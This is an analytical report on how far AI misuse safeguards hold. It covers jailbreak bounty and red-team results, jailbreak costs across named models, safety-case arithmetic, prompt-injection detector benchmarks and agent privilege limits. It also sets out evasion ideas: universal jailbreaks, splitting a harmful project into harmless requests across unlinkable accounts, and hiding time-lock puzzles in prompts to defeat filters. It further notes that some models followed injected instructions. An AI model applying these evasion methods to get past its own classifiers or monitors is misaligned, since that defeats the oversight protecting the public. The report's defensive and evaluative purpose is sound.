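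Over 198,000 attempts, the probe system's estimated rate ranges from 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which includes the oldest design's rate of 0.019. If the probe system were exactly as weak as that design, Anthropic would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

The evidence for the three newer systems is stronger when their results are combined. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. If all four systems were equally strong, the oldest would account for 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. So exchange classifiers probably helped, but the counts provide almost no evidence about which of the three newer systems is best.

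Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat every attempt as independent, and a participant may send thousands of variations on one idea. Anthropic also changed the test for the cascade and the probe system. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their checklists. More money and better information should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

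Four attacks on the oldest design got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, after what participants reported was an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, but took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty program achieved this against the cascade, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The probe system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without anyone finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. That result needs an important qualification, because the cascade had also passed that test, with nearly three times as many attempts, and better-equipped people still broke it.

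### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two years of testing. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The jailbreaks did become harder to find. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one.

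A comparison of two systems can't establish a trend by itself, and the testers used the 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. If nobody had published it, the earlier system might have lasted much longer. The testers had also improved in the meantime. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) explained that the team builds more sophisticated attacks whenever developers strengthen their defenses. The ratio could therefore be too high or too low, but the later system required a new attack instead of a public one, which is a real improvement.

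The improvement is also narrow. According to Davies, one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others 5 hours.

Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It measured capability by each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into its defenses.

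The weak correlation doesn't prove that, because it doesn't include any measure of investment. The gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes is better evidence. Both times come from the same model, so capability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes it to the extra protection that companies have built around biology. Part of the gap may have another cause, since AISI notes that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying people.

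Expert hours may soon be a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, success depends more on computing power and account access than on human persistence.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group reports that it sent several hundred thousand attack prompts to four models under identical conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

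Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every domain tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost over $14,000.

The comparison is unusually useful because one outside group tested all four models the same way. The gap is more informative than the $14,000 figure, which applies to an attacker who relies on FAR.AI's toolkit. That toolkit combines known kinds of attack, and the group held some attacks back. For some models, adding real expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

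*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that, of the jailbreaks the security company 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Testing was cut short when Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, so 11 is a minimum and the improvement over the Opus models may be smaller than these counts suggest.

The findings of eleven working jailbreaks and no universal one can both be right, because many jailbreaks are narrow and Anthropic had added another classifier by the time FAR.AI published its results in late July. As Anthropic points out, developers have no agreed scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is. A drop from 130 jailbreaks to 11 therefore doesn't show that the danger fell twelvefold.

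### From a blocked request to harm avoided

All these tests concern how hard it is to get an answer. The number of attacks that a model adds to the world depends on three other things as well:

extra attacks = A × g × h × c

- A is the number of people who seriously try to use the model for an attack.
- g is the share of them who get past the safeguards.
- h is the share of those who then get help they couldn't have got from other tools.
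- c is the chance that this help turns a failed attack into a successful one.

Suppose 1,000 people try, h is 20% and c is 1%. If 90% get through without a guardrail and 10% with it, the model adds 1.8 attacks without the guardrail and 0.2 with it, so the guardrail prevents 1.6. If only 10 people try, the same guardrail prevents 0.016 attacks, even though its test results would be identical.

The share of people who get through can also differ from the share of requests that get through, because a person can try repeatedly and may need help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues made a rough model of projects with many steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. If a project has ten steps and needs a detailed answer at every one, the chance of getting them all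 is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Their own model gives some credit for partial answers, and it still suggests that the safeguards could cut the help available for long projects by several orders of magnitude.

That result depends on the steps being independent. A universal jailbreak would work on most of them, and an attacker who fails at one step can try again, ask another model or look up the answer. The calculation is therefore more reassuring about an attacker with a few weak jailbreaks than about one with a universal jailbreak.

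Multiplying averages can mislead in the opposite direction, because the people who are best at getting past safeguards may need the help least. Take 900 novices and 100 skilled people:

| | Get through | Of those, gain help they couldn't get elsewhere | People helped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 novices | 1% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 100 skilled people | 50% | 5% | 2.5 |

About 6 people get meaningful help. Multiplying the averages for the whole group (5.9% and 36.5%) would give about 22. But if one of the skilled people posts a working jailbreak online and half the novices use it, the total rises to about 183. So how quickly a developer notices and fixes a published jailbreak can matter more than how long the first one took to find.

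Getting past a guardrail can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used harmless science questions to test two attack methods of the kind that had worked on the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the GPQA Diamond questions right. With one method it got 49%, and with the other 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one couldn't rely on the answers from either method. Other methods may do less damage, and the jailbreaks AISI found did very little damage.

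### Safety cases for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The format comes from fields such as defense. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. Once the model can, the developer needs a control case, which relies on safeguards.

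Clymer and colleagues wrote a detailed example of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. It is the most complete published attempt to turn red-teaming results into an estimate of risk, and it has three stages.

In the first stage, specialists write a set of requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer plots how many requests each person has fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer doesn't ban red-teamers, because that would waste their time. Instead, whenever a real user would have been banned, it adds the hours needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures, to the red-teamer's total.

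In the second stage, the developer estimates how the chance of a successful attack rises with the time someone spends on it, and how much time attackers are willing to spend. It does this first without the model, then with the unprotected model, and finally with the safeguards, which use up some of the attacker's time. The estimated risk is the difference between the case with the safeguarded model and the case without the model.

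The third stage continues after release. Red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses, and the developer keeps updating the estimate. The developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access before the risk crosses a preset limit. The example allows a month for this, a figure Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in.

Here is a much simplified version with invented numbers. It assumes that evading the safeguards takes two months.

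| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 2% | 10% | 9% |
| **Successes per 1,000 attempts** | | **1.25** | **8.2** | **4.75** |

The unprotected model adds about 7 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, and the protected one adds 3.5. The safeguards remove all the added risk from people who give up within three months, but almost none from the 5% who will spend a year. All of the remaining 3.5 comes from that 5%.

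Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and their novice has up to $30,000. The red-team delays are short by comparison, whether seven hours or the 30 hours it took to find the one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's probe system. An attacker with that much money could also pay a bill of $14,000. But those figures come from experts or specialized tools, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. Account bans and fixes that force the attacker to start over add more time.

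The method's main strength is that it requires developers to write down assumptions that are otherwise easy to skip. For example, a developer has to argue that its red-teamers are on average more competent than real novices, and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. But several inputs, including how long attackers will persist, require expert judgment, so a precise-looking output can rest on a guess. The example also covers only novices, so a developer would need a separate argument that skilled groups and governments gain nothing important from the model.

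### Which numbers come from real use

Evidence from real use is most helpful for establishing whether attackers exist, and the clearest cases are cyberattacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a US defense contractor, cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in the fall of 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country in August 2026. Such cases show that A isn't zero, but not how large it is, because successful attackers try not to be noticed. A is even less certain for biological weapons.

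Flag rates from real traffic can't show how many people get past a classifier, because they leave out everyone it missed. Estimates of that number therefore come from red-teaming. Unlike attackers, red-teamers have permission and often receive feedback, but they also stop once they have earned the reward, and there are far fewer of them than users of a popular chatbot.

Controlled experiments provide the best evidence of how much help a model adds. AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean about 34% of the AI group had too.

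That is a large effect, but writing a protocol doesn't show that someone could make the virus. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding may partly reflect motivation, since keen people would both use the model more and work harder.

No comparable data exist for the last number, the chance that extra help leads to a mass-casualty attack. Such attacks are so rare that even a large change in the risk might not show up for decades. Developers making a safety case therefore have to rely on expert judgment to estimate it.

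### If the attacker downloads another model

AISI's experiment compared AI with the internet, but someone whom Claude refuses can also turn to another AI model, most obviously an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer can't monitor or ban users, and users can often train away its refusals cheaply. If such a model is as good as Claude, h is zero.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 separate security tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. On the separate tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus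 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests.

The open models' own safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI asked again. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. Barry's separate estimate for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, agrees fairly well with AISI's.

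The objection is partly right, because a guardrail on a leading model can't keep its present abilities from attackers for long. It can delay their access, and the value of the delay depends on how much models improve in those months. When progress is slow, an attacker who switches to an open model loses little. But in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever measured, so attackers relying on open models four to seven months behind were at a serious disadvantage.

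Such a delay can end when a downloadable model catches up, as AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the newest closed models. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, became available to download in November and matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. By this measure, the guardrails on Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model, kept those cyber skills from the public for about five months.

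A five-month lead is useful if defenders use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar, because those fixes will still work once attackers catch up. If defenders do nothing, the guardrail mostly delays the attacks. Newer closed models keep appearing, each with its own lead, so a developer that keeps its guardrails up protects whichever abilities are newest, each only until attackers can get it elsewhere.

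AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests, and there is some reason to think open models could lag further behind closed models in biology. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" level for biological risk. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well in open models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

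An attacker may not need an open model. FAR.AI's results suggest that someone blocked by Fable 5's guardrails could get past Grok 4.5's for $58. If so, Fable's guardrails only prevent misuse of abilities that Grok lacks, and Anthropic can't change that by strengthening its own classifiers.

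## Why deliberate attacks still succeed

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Attacks now take more time and resources because classifiers have improved, but attackers keep several advantages no matter how well developers train the classifiers.

### Attackers can retry and adapt

A developer has to choose a guardrail's training data and threshold before deploying it. Attackers can then practice on the live product and learn from each refusal, while the guardrail stays the same until the developer updates it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that most of the published defenses it tested against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed once attackers adapted to them.

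An attacker also needs only one opening, while the developer has to cover every wording and format that people might use. No training set can include them all, so a classifier has to generalize from the examples it has, and sometimes it does so badly. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined PIGuard, a small prompt injection detector that had trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts in a public collection, as short, separate prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside records from a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases using attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the cases using the nine new attacks. Nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped once the surrounding text changed.

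Developers adapt too. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June in response to a reported bypass, and the classifier blocks that bypass in over 99% of cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But developers can fix only the jailbreaks they know about, and people who want to misuse one have good reason to keep it secret.

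### A small model guards a larger one

A classifier that checks all traffic has to use little compute, so it is usually smaller than the model it guards. The main model may therefore correctly interpret inputs that the classifier cannot, and an attacker can look for such gaps. These gaps may grow if a developer releases a more capable main model and keeps the old classifier.

A linear probe avoids part of this problem by using the main model's activations. Anthropic has also begun to have the main model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each response to have Claude report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation,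 and the assessor becomes more capable whenever the main model does.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. At that false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags, which is why the priority score matters. The assessment also comes too late to stop the answer being assessed. And a user who has misled the model about the purpose of a conversation may well have distorted its assessment too. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

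### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

Some misuse contains no harmful request. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and help with interview questions. Millions of honest applicants ask for the same things. A more accurate classifier wouldn't catch this misuse, because no single exchange contains evidence of harm.

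*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each divided into three to nine steps (six on average). To check that each step looked harmless on its own, the researchers gave it to three guard models without the rest of the task.

The obvious remedy is account review, which judges a user's requests together. Suppose 1 in 100,000 users is working on a harmful project, and each of six requests is twice as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. If each request counts as independent evidence, the odds after all six are:

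(1 / 100,000) × 2⁶ ≈ 1 / 1,600

That is far too low to justify a ban. If each request were ten times as likely to come from such a user, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favor of misuse. But if the six requests came from six accounts that the developer couldn't connect, the odds for each account would be 1 in 10,000. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves and tests a more general version of this limit, which applies when a monitor can't group harmless requests in any recognizable way.

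An attacker who divides a project must already know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, as *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out. Someone who knows that much may gain little from the model, although a weaker model without safeguards might supply part of the plan. Agents also give monitors more evidence than chatbots do. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent often does something recognizably harmful, such as accessing credentials, several steps before the project is complete. A monitor that catches this can still prevent the final harm.

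### Judging meaning from text alone

Better engineering might reduce all these difficulties, but Glukhov and colleagues looked for limits that no engineering could remove. They distinguish filters that search for particular words or patterns from filters that judge what a text means, as safety classifiers try to do.

Their argument about computer code relies on Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem shows that if some programs do a certain thing, such as act as malware, and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it does. The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover real ones. It also rules out only a filter that is always right, so a filter can still be right about most programs, or block every program it can't verify and accept the false positives.

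The argument about a model's answers is closer to practice because it covers texts of limited length. If a reversible rule turns a harmful text into another text, the new text is just as harmful to a reader who knows how to reverse the rule, so a filter based on meaning should block both.

Now take a forbidden text x and a permitted text y. Some reversible rule turns x into y. A filter that receives only y, and has no information about which rules the reader knows, can't exclude the possibility that y is x in disguise. It therefore has to block y, and the same reasoning applies to every other permitted text. If Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, and P is the set that the filter permits, only two possibilities remain:

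P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

The filter must block everything or nothing.

This proof assumes a model that can apply the rule accurately, which was doubtful in 2023 but is much less so now. It also assumes that the filter receives only the answer, whereas some filters, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, also read the question. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover such filters, or methods that read the model's internal representations, though they expect guarantees for those to be hard to establish too. A cautious developer could also block any answer the filter can't interpret, though this would inconvenience people with a good reason for wanting one.

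The result rules out a filter that judges meaning perfectly from the output alone. It gives no error rate for real classifiers, so a real classifier could still stop nearly all attackers. The paper's practical advice is to treat misuse as a security problem and to use access controls and user monitoring alongside filters.

### A puzzle the filter has no time to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about the difference in computing power between a filter and its model. The filter runs much faster than the model and must let nearly all ordinary prompts through. Its developer can send the model prompts and study the answers during training, but the filter can't read the model's internals in use.

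The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind asks for this number:

f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. As far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know the two primes.

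If n = 11 × 13 = 143, r = 2 and t = 10, ten rounds of squaring modulo n give 4, 16, 113, 42, 48, 16, 113, 42, 48 and finally 16. The maker instead divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (11 − 1) × (13 − 1) = 120, which leaves a remainder of 64, and then calculates 2⁶⁴ mod 143, which also gives 16 but takes six rounds. With a 2,048-bit n and a billion rounds, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications.

Ball and colleagues then construct an artificial model that finds a puzzle hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt, solves it and follows the instruction it contains. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish that prompt from a harmless one. The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist and that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide one. Most cryptographers believe such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it.

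The theorem proves only that such models exist, not that every model is like this. An ordinary chatbot would not normally look for puzzles in its prompts, and the paper acknowledges that its model may seem contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a universal method that would produce, for any model, an external filter that uses much less compute than the model and catches every harmful prompt. It does not rule out a low-compute filter that works well on a particular model, a filter as powerful as the model, or a probe that reads the model's internals. The paper's broader conclusion, that external filters can't achieve safety, goes further than its proof.

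Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a flaw that had once looked theoretical. Ball and colleagues also question whether a filter as powerful as the model would help, since the developer would then have to make sure the filter was safe. This objection is fair when the developer distrusts the main model, but it is weaker when the concern is human misuse, because the developer may then reasonably trust a second copy of its own model to look for attacks.

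Another of their theorems shows that a model's harmful answers can be indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model does. The proof uses a measure of harm that no efficient program can compute. Harm of this kind might resemble that of a complex business plan whose recommendations subtly exclude certain customers. The theorem has little bearing on instructions for a nerve agent, which a competent chemist can recognize.

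### Instructions in the material a model reads

Jailbreaks come from the user, but prompt injection comes from whoever wrote the web page, email or file that the model reads, and the user is usually the victim. Vetting or banning users therefore does little to stop it. The injected text also may not mention anything dangerous. For example, a request to forward a file is normal from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email.

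*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because database software can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the untrusted parts and train the model to ignore instructions there, which makes attacks harder, but nothing enforces the separation. A detector in front of the model has the same problem, so it has to guess which sentences are meant as instructions.

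David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases, and advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI largely agrees, and has said that prompt injection may never be fully "solved", as Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. Filters that sort inputs into malicious and ordinary don't usually catch the fully developed attacks, because spotting them is like spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported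 to OpenAI in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

OpenAI also searches for weaknesses in its own browser agent so that it can fix them before others exploit them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), that looks for ways to mislead the agent.

### Detectors' misses and false alarms

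Liu tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on the tool results an agent reads. The main tests used two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu first ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without an attack, so every flag on the results was a false alarm. Liu then added known attacks and measured how many each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless material. For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

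| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default threshold | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
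| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

False alarms add up because an agent reads several outputs per task, about 3.5 on average in AgentDojo, and one flag can end the task. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. A buyer who relied on the BIPIA benchmark would choose PIGuard, which misses 98% of the attacks in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not the particular attacks in the test. Horizon-Labs, which did best in both simulations, was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, similar to what an agent reads.

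Even these catch rates are optimistic, because the attacks were fixed in advance and Liu set each threshold using the same harmless material as the test. The two large simulations were also less messy than real websites.

In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the AI search company Perplexity, came closer to real use by collecting injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites. They paired each page with a matching clean one. The miss rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates for pages in HTML, the code behind a web page.

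| Model used as detector | Clean pages flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (Perplexity's own) | 1.4% | about 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | about 20% |
| Jev 1.13 | 13.7% | about 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | about 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | about 1% |

Perplexity's small detector beat much larger general models, but it had trained on pages from the same collection. The way the researchers chose the pages also makes every detector look better than it is. They started with pages that an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, then asked three language models, twice each, whether each page contained an injection. They kept only pages with at least four yes votes out of six, so the test excluded subtle attacks that those models missed. Even a model that can recognize an attack may not resist it. Some models identified an injection when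 asked to look for one, then followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

False alarms are especially hard to eliminate when people write about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. They selected these prompts to provoke mistakes, so the result doesn't estimate the false alarm rate in everyday use. None of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher and these false alarms at 10% or lower. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar artificial prompts, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained.

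### Limiting what an agent can do

Even if some attacks will always get through, a developer can limit the damage they do. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's email can't use any tool that the stranger couldn't. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so deceiving the model doesn't let an attacker change it.

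Suppose an attack deceives a shop's refund agent 10% of the time and the agent can refund up to $10,000. The average loss per attempt is at most:

0.10 × $10,000 = $1,000

A detector that catches 80% of successful attacks brings this down to $200, until attackers learn to evade it. A fixed limit of $100 per refund brings it down to $10, and stays in force however cleverly they write. (An attacker may try many times, so the shop would need a limit on total refunds too.)

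These limits make an agent less useful. With the $100 limit, a customer who is owed $400 has to wait for a human. An assistant that can't send messages once it has read a stranger's email can summarize an inbox but can't answer the emails in it. Some designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans the agent's actions. That suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, but not tasks where the agent needs the untrusted text to decide what to do next, such as following the setup instructions on a website.

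OpenAI tries to keep ChatGPT more useful by restricting only particular combinations of actions. ChatGPT can read untrusted pages and open links, but a link that would send information from the conversation to a third party triggers a check. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and looks for another way to do the task. This interrupts fewer tasks than a complete ban, but it relies on users to read the confirmation, and people who see many such requests may approve them out of habit.

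*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, takes a similar view. It lists choices about memory, access to tools and delegation between agents as significant in containing or amplifying these vulnerabilities. A detector that catches 80% of attacks with few false alarms is still worth using with an agent that has limited powers, but it is a poor reason to give the agent unlimited powers.

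### Raising the cost without stopping everyone

Anthropic accepts that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It defends classifiers on the grounds that they make attackers work much harder, and that most of the jailbreaks attackers find give them little, partly because of the safety margin. Training, account review and later fixes limit what someone can do with a more serious breach.

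The extra cost deters attackers more when a jailbreak stops working sooner. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would probably cost over $14,000 to find. If it worked for 70 days, the attacker would pay over $200 per day of access. If Anthropic found and fixed it within a day, the attacker would pay over $14,000 for that one day. Fixing jailbreaks quickly can therefore deter attackers as effectively as a much stronger classifier, if the developer notices them.

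The cost of an attack deters a government or a committed terrorist group less than it deters a fraudster who expects to make $5,000. Attackers can also share the cost. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This was one of the two models for which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak using its own toolkit.

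The impossibility results don't refute Anthropic's argument, because it never depended on perfect guardrails. Its practical weakness is that saying most jailbreaks are minor requires a way to measure how serious each one is, and developers had no common scale until the summer of 2026.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. The proposal came as the US government lifted the export controls that had taken Fable 5 offline.

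| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Considerably speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

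A fuller draft followed once Fable 5 was back in service. Anthropic named the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can't be lower than this, but it can be higher, for instance if there is no quick fix or the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores.

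Adding the scores may look odd, because the danger of a jailbreak is closer to a product: how much it helps, times how many tasks it works on, times how many people can use it. But Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the scores behave roughly like logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

The special rule for capability gain fits this reading, since anything multiplied by zero is zero.

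A jailbreak's rating can change even if the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would add no capability. A rating can also rise overnight, because a secret technique scores low for discoverability until someone posts it online. Developers would therefore need to re-rate old jailbreaks periodically.

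In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the scale and called for other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. Their main complaint is that developers usually grade reports about their own products, often by unpublished rules, and a serious grade embarrasses them. The CJS draft makes the rules public but still leaves room for judgment, such as which existing tools to compare against. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and set a deadline for publication, as a similar center has done for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

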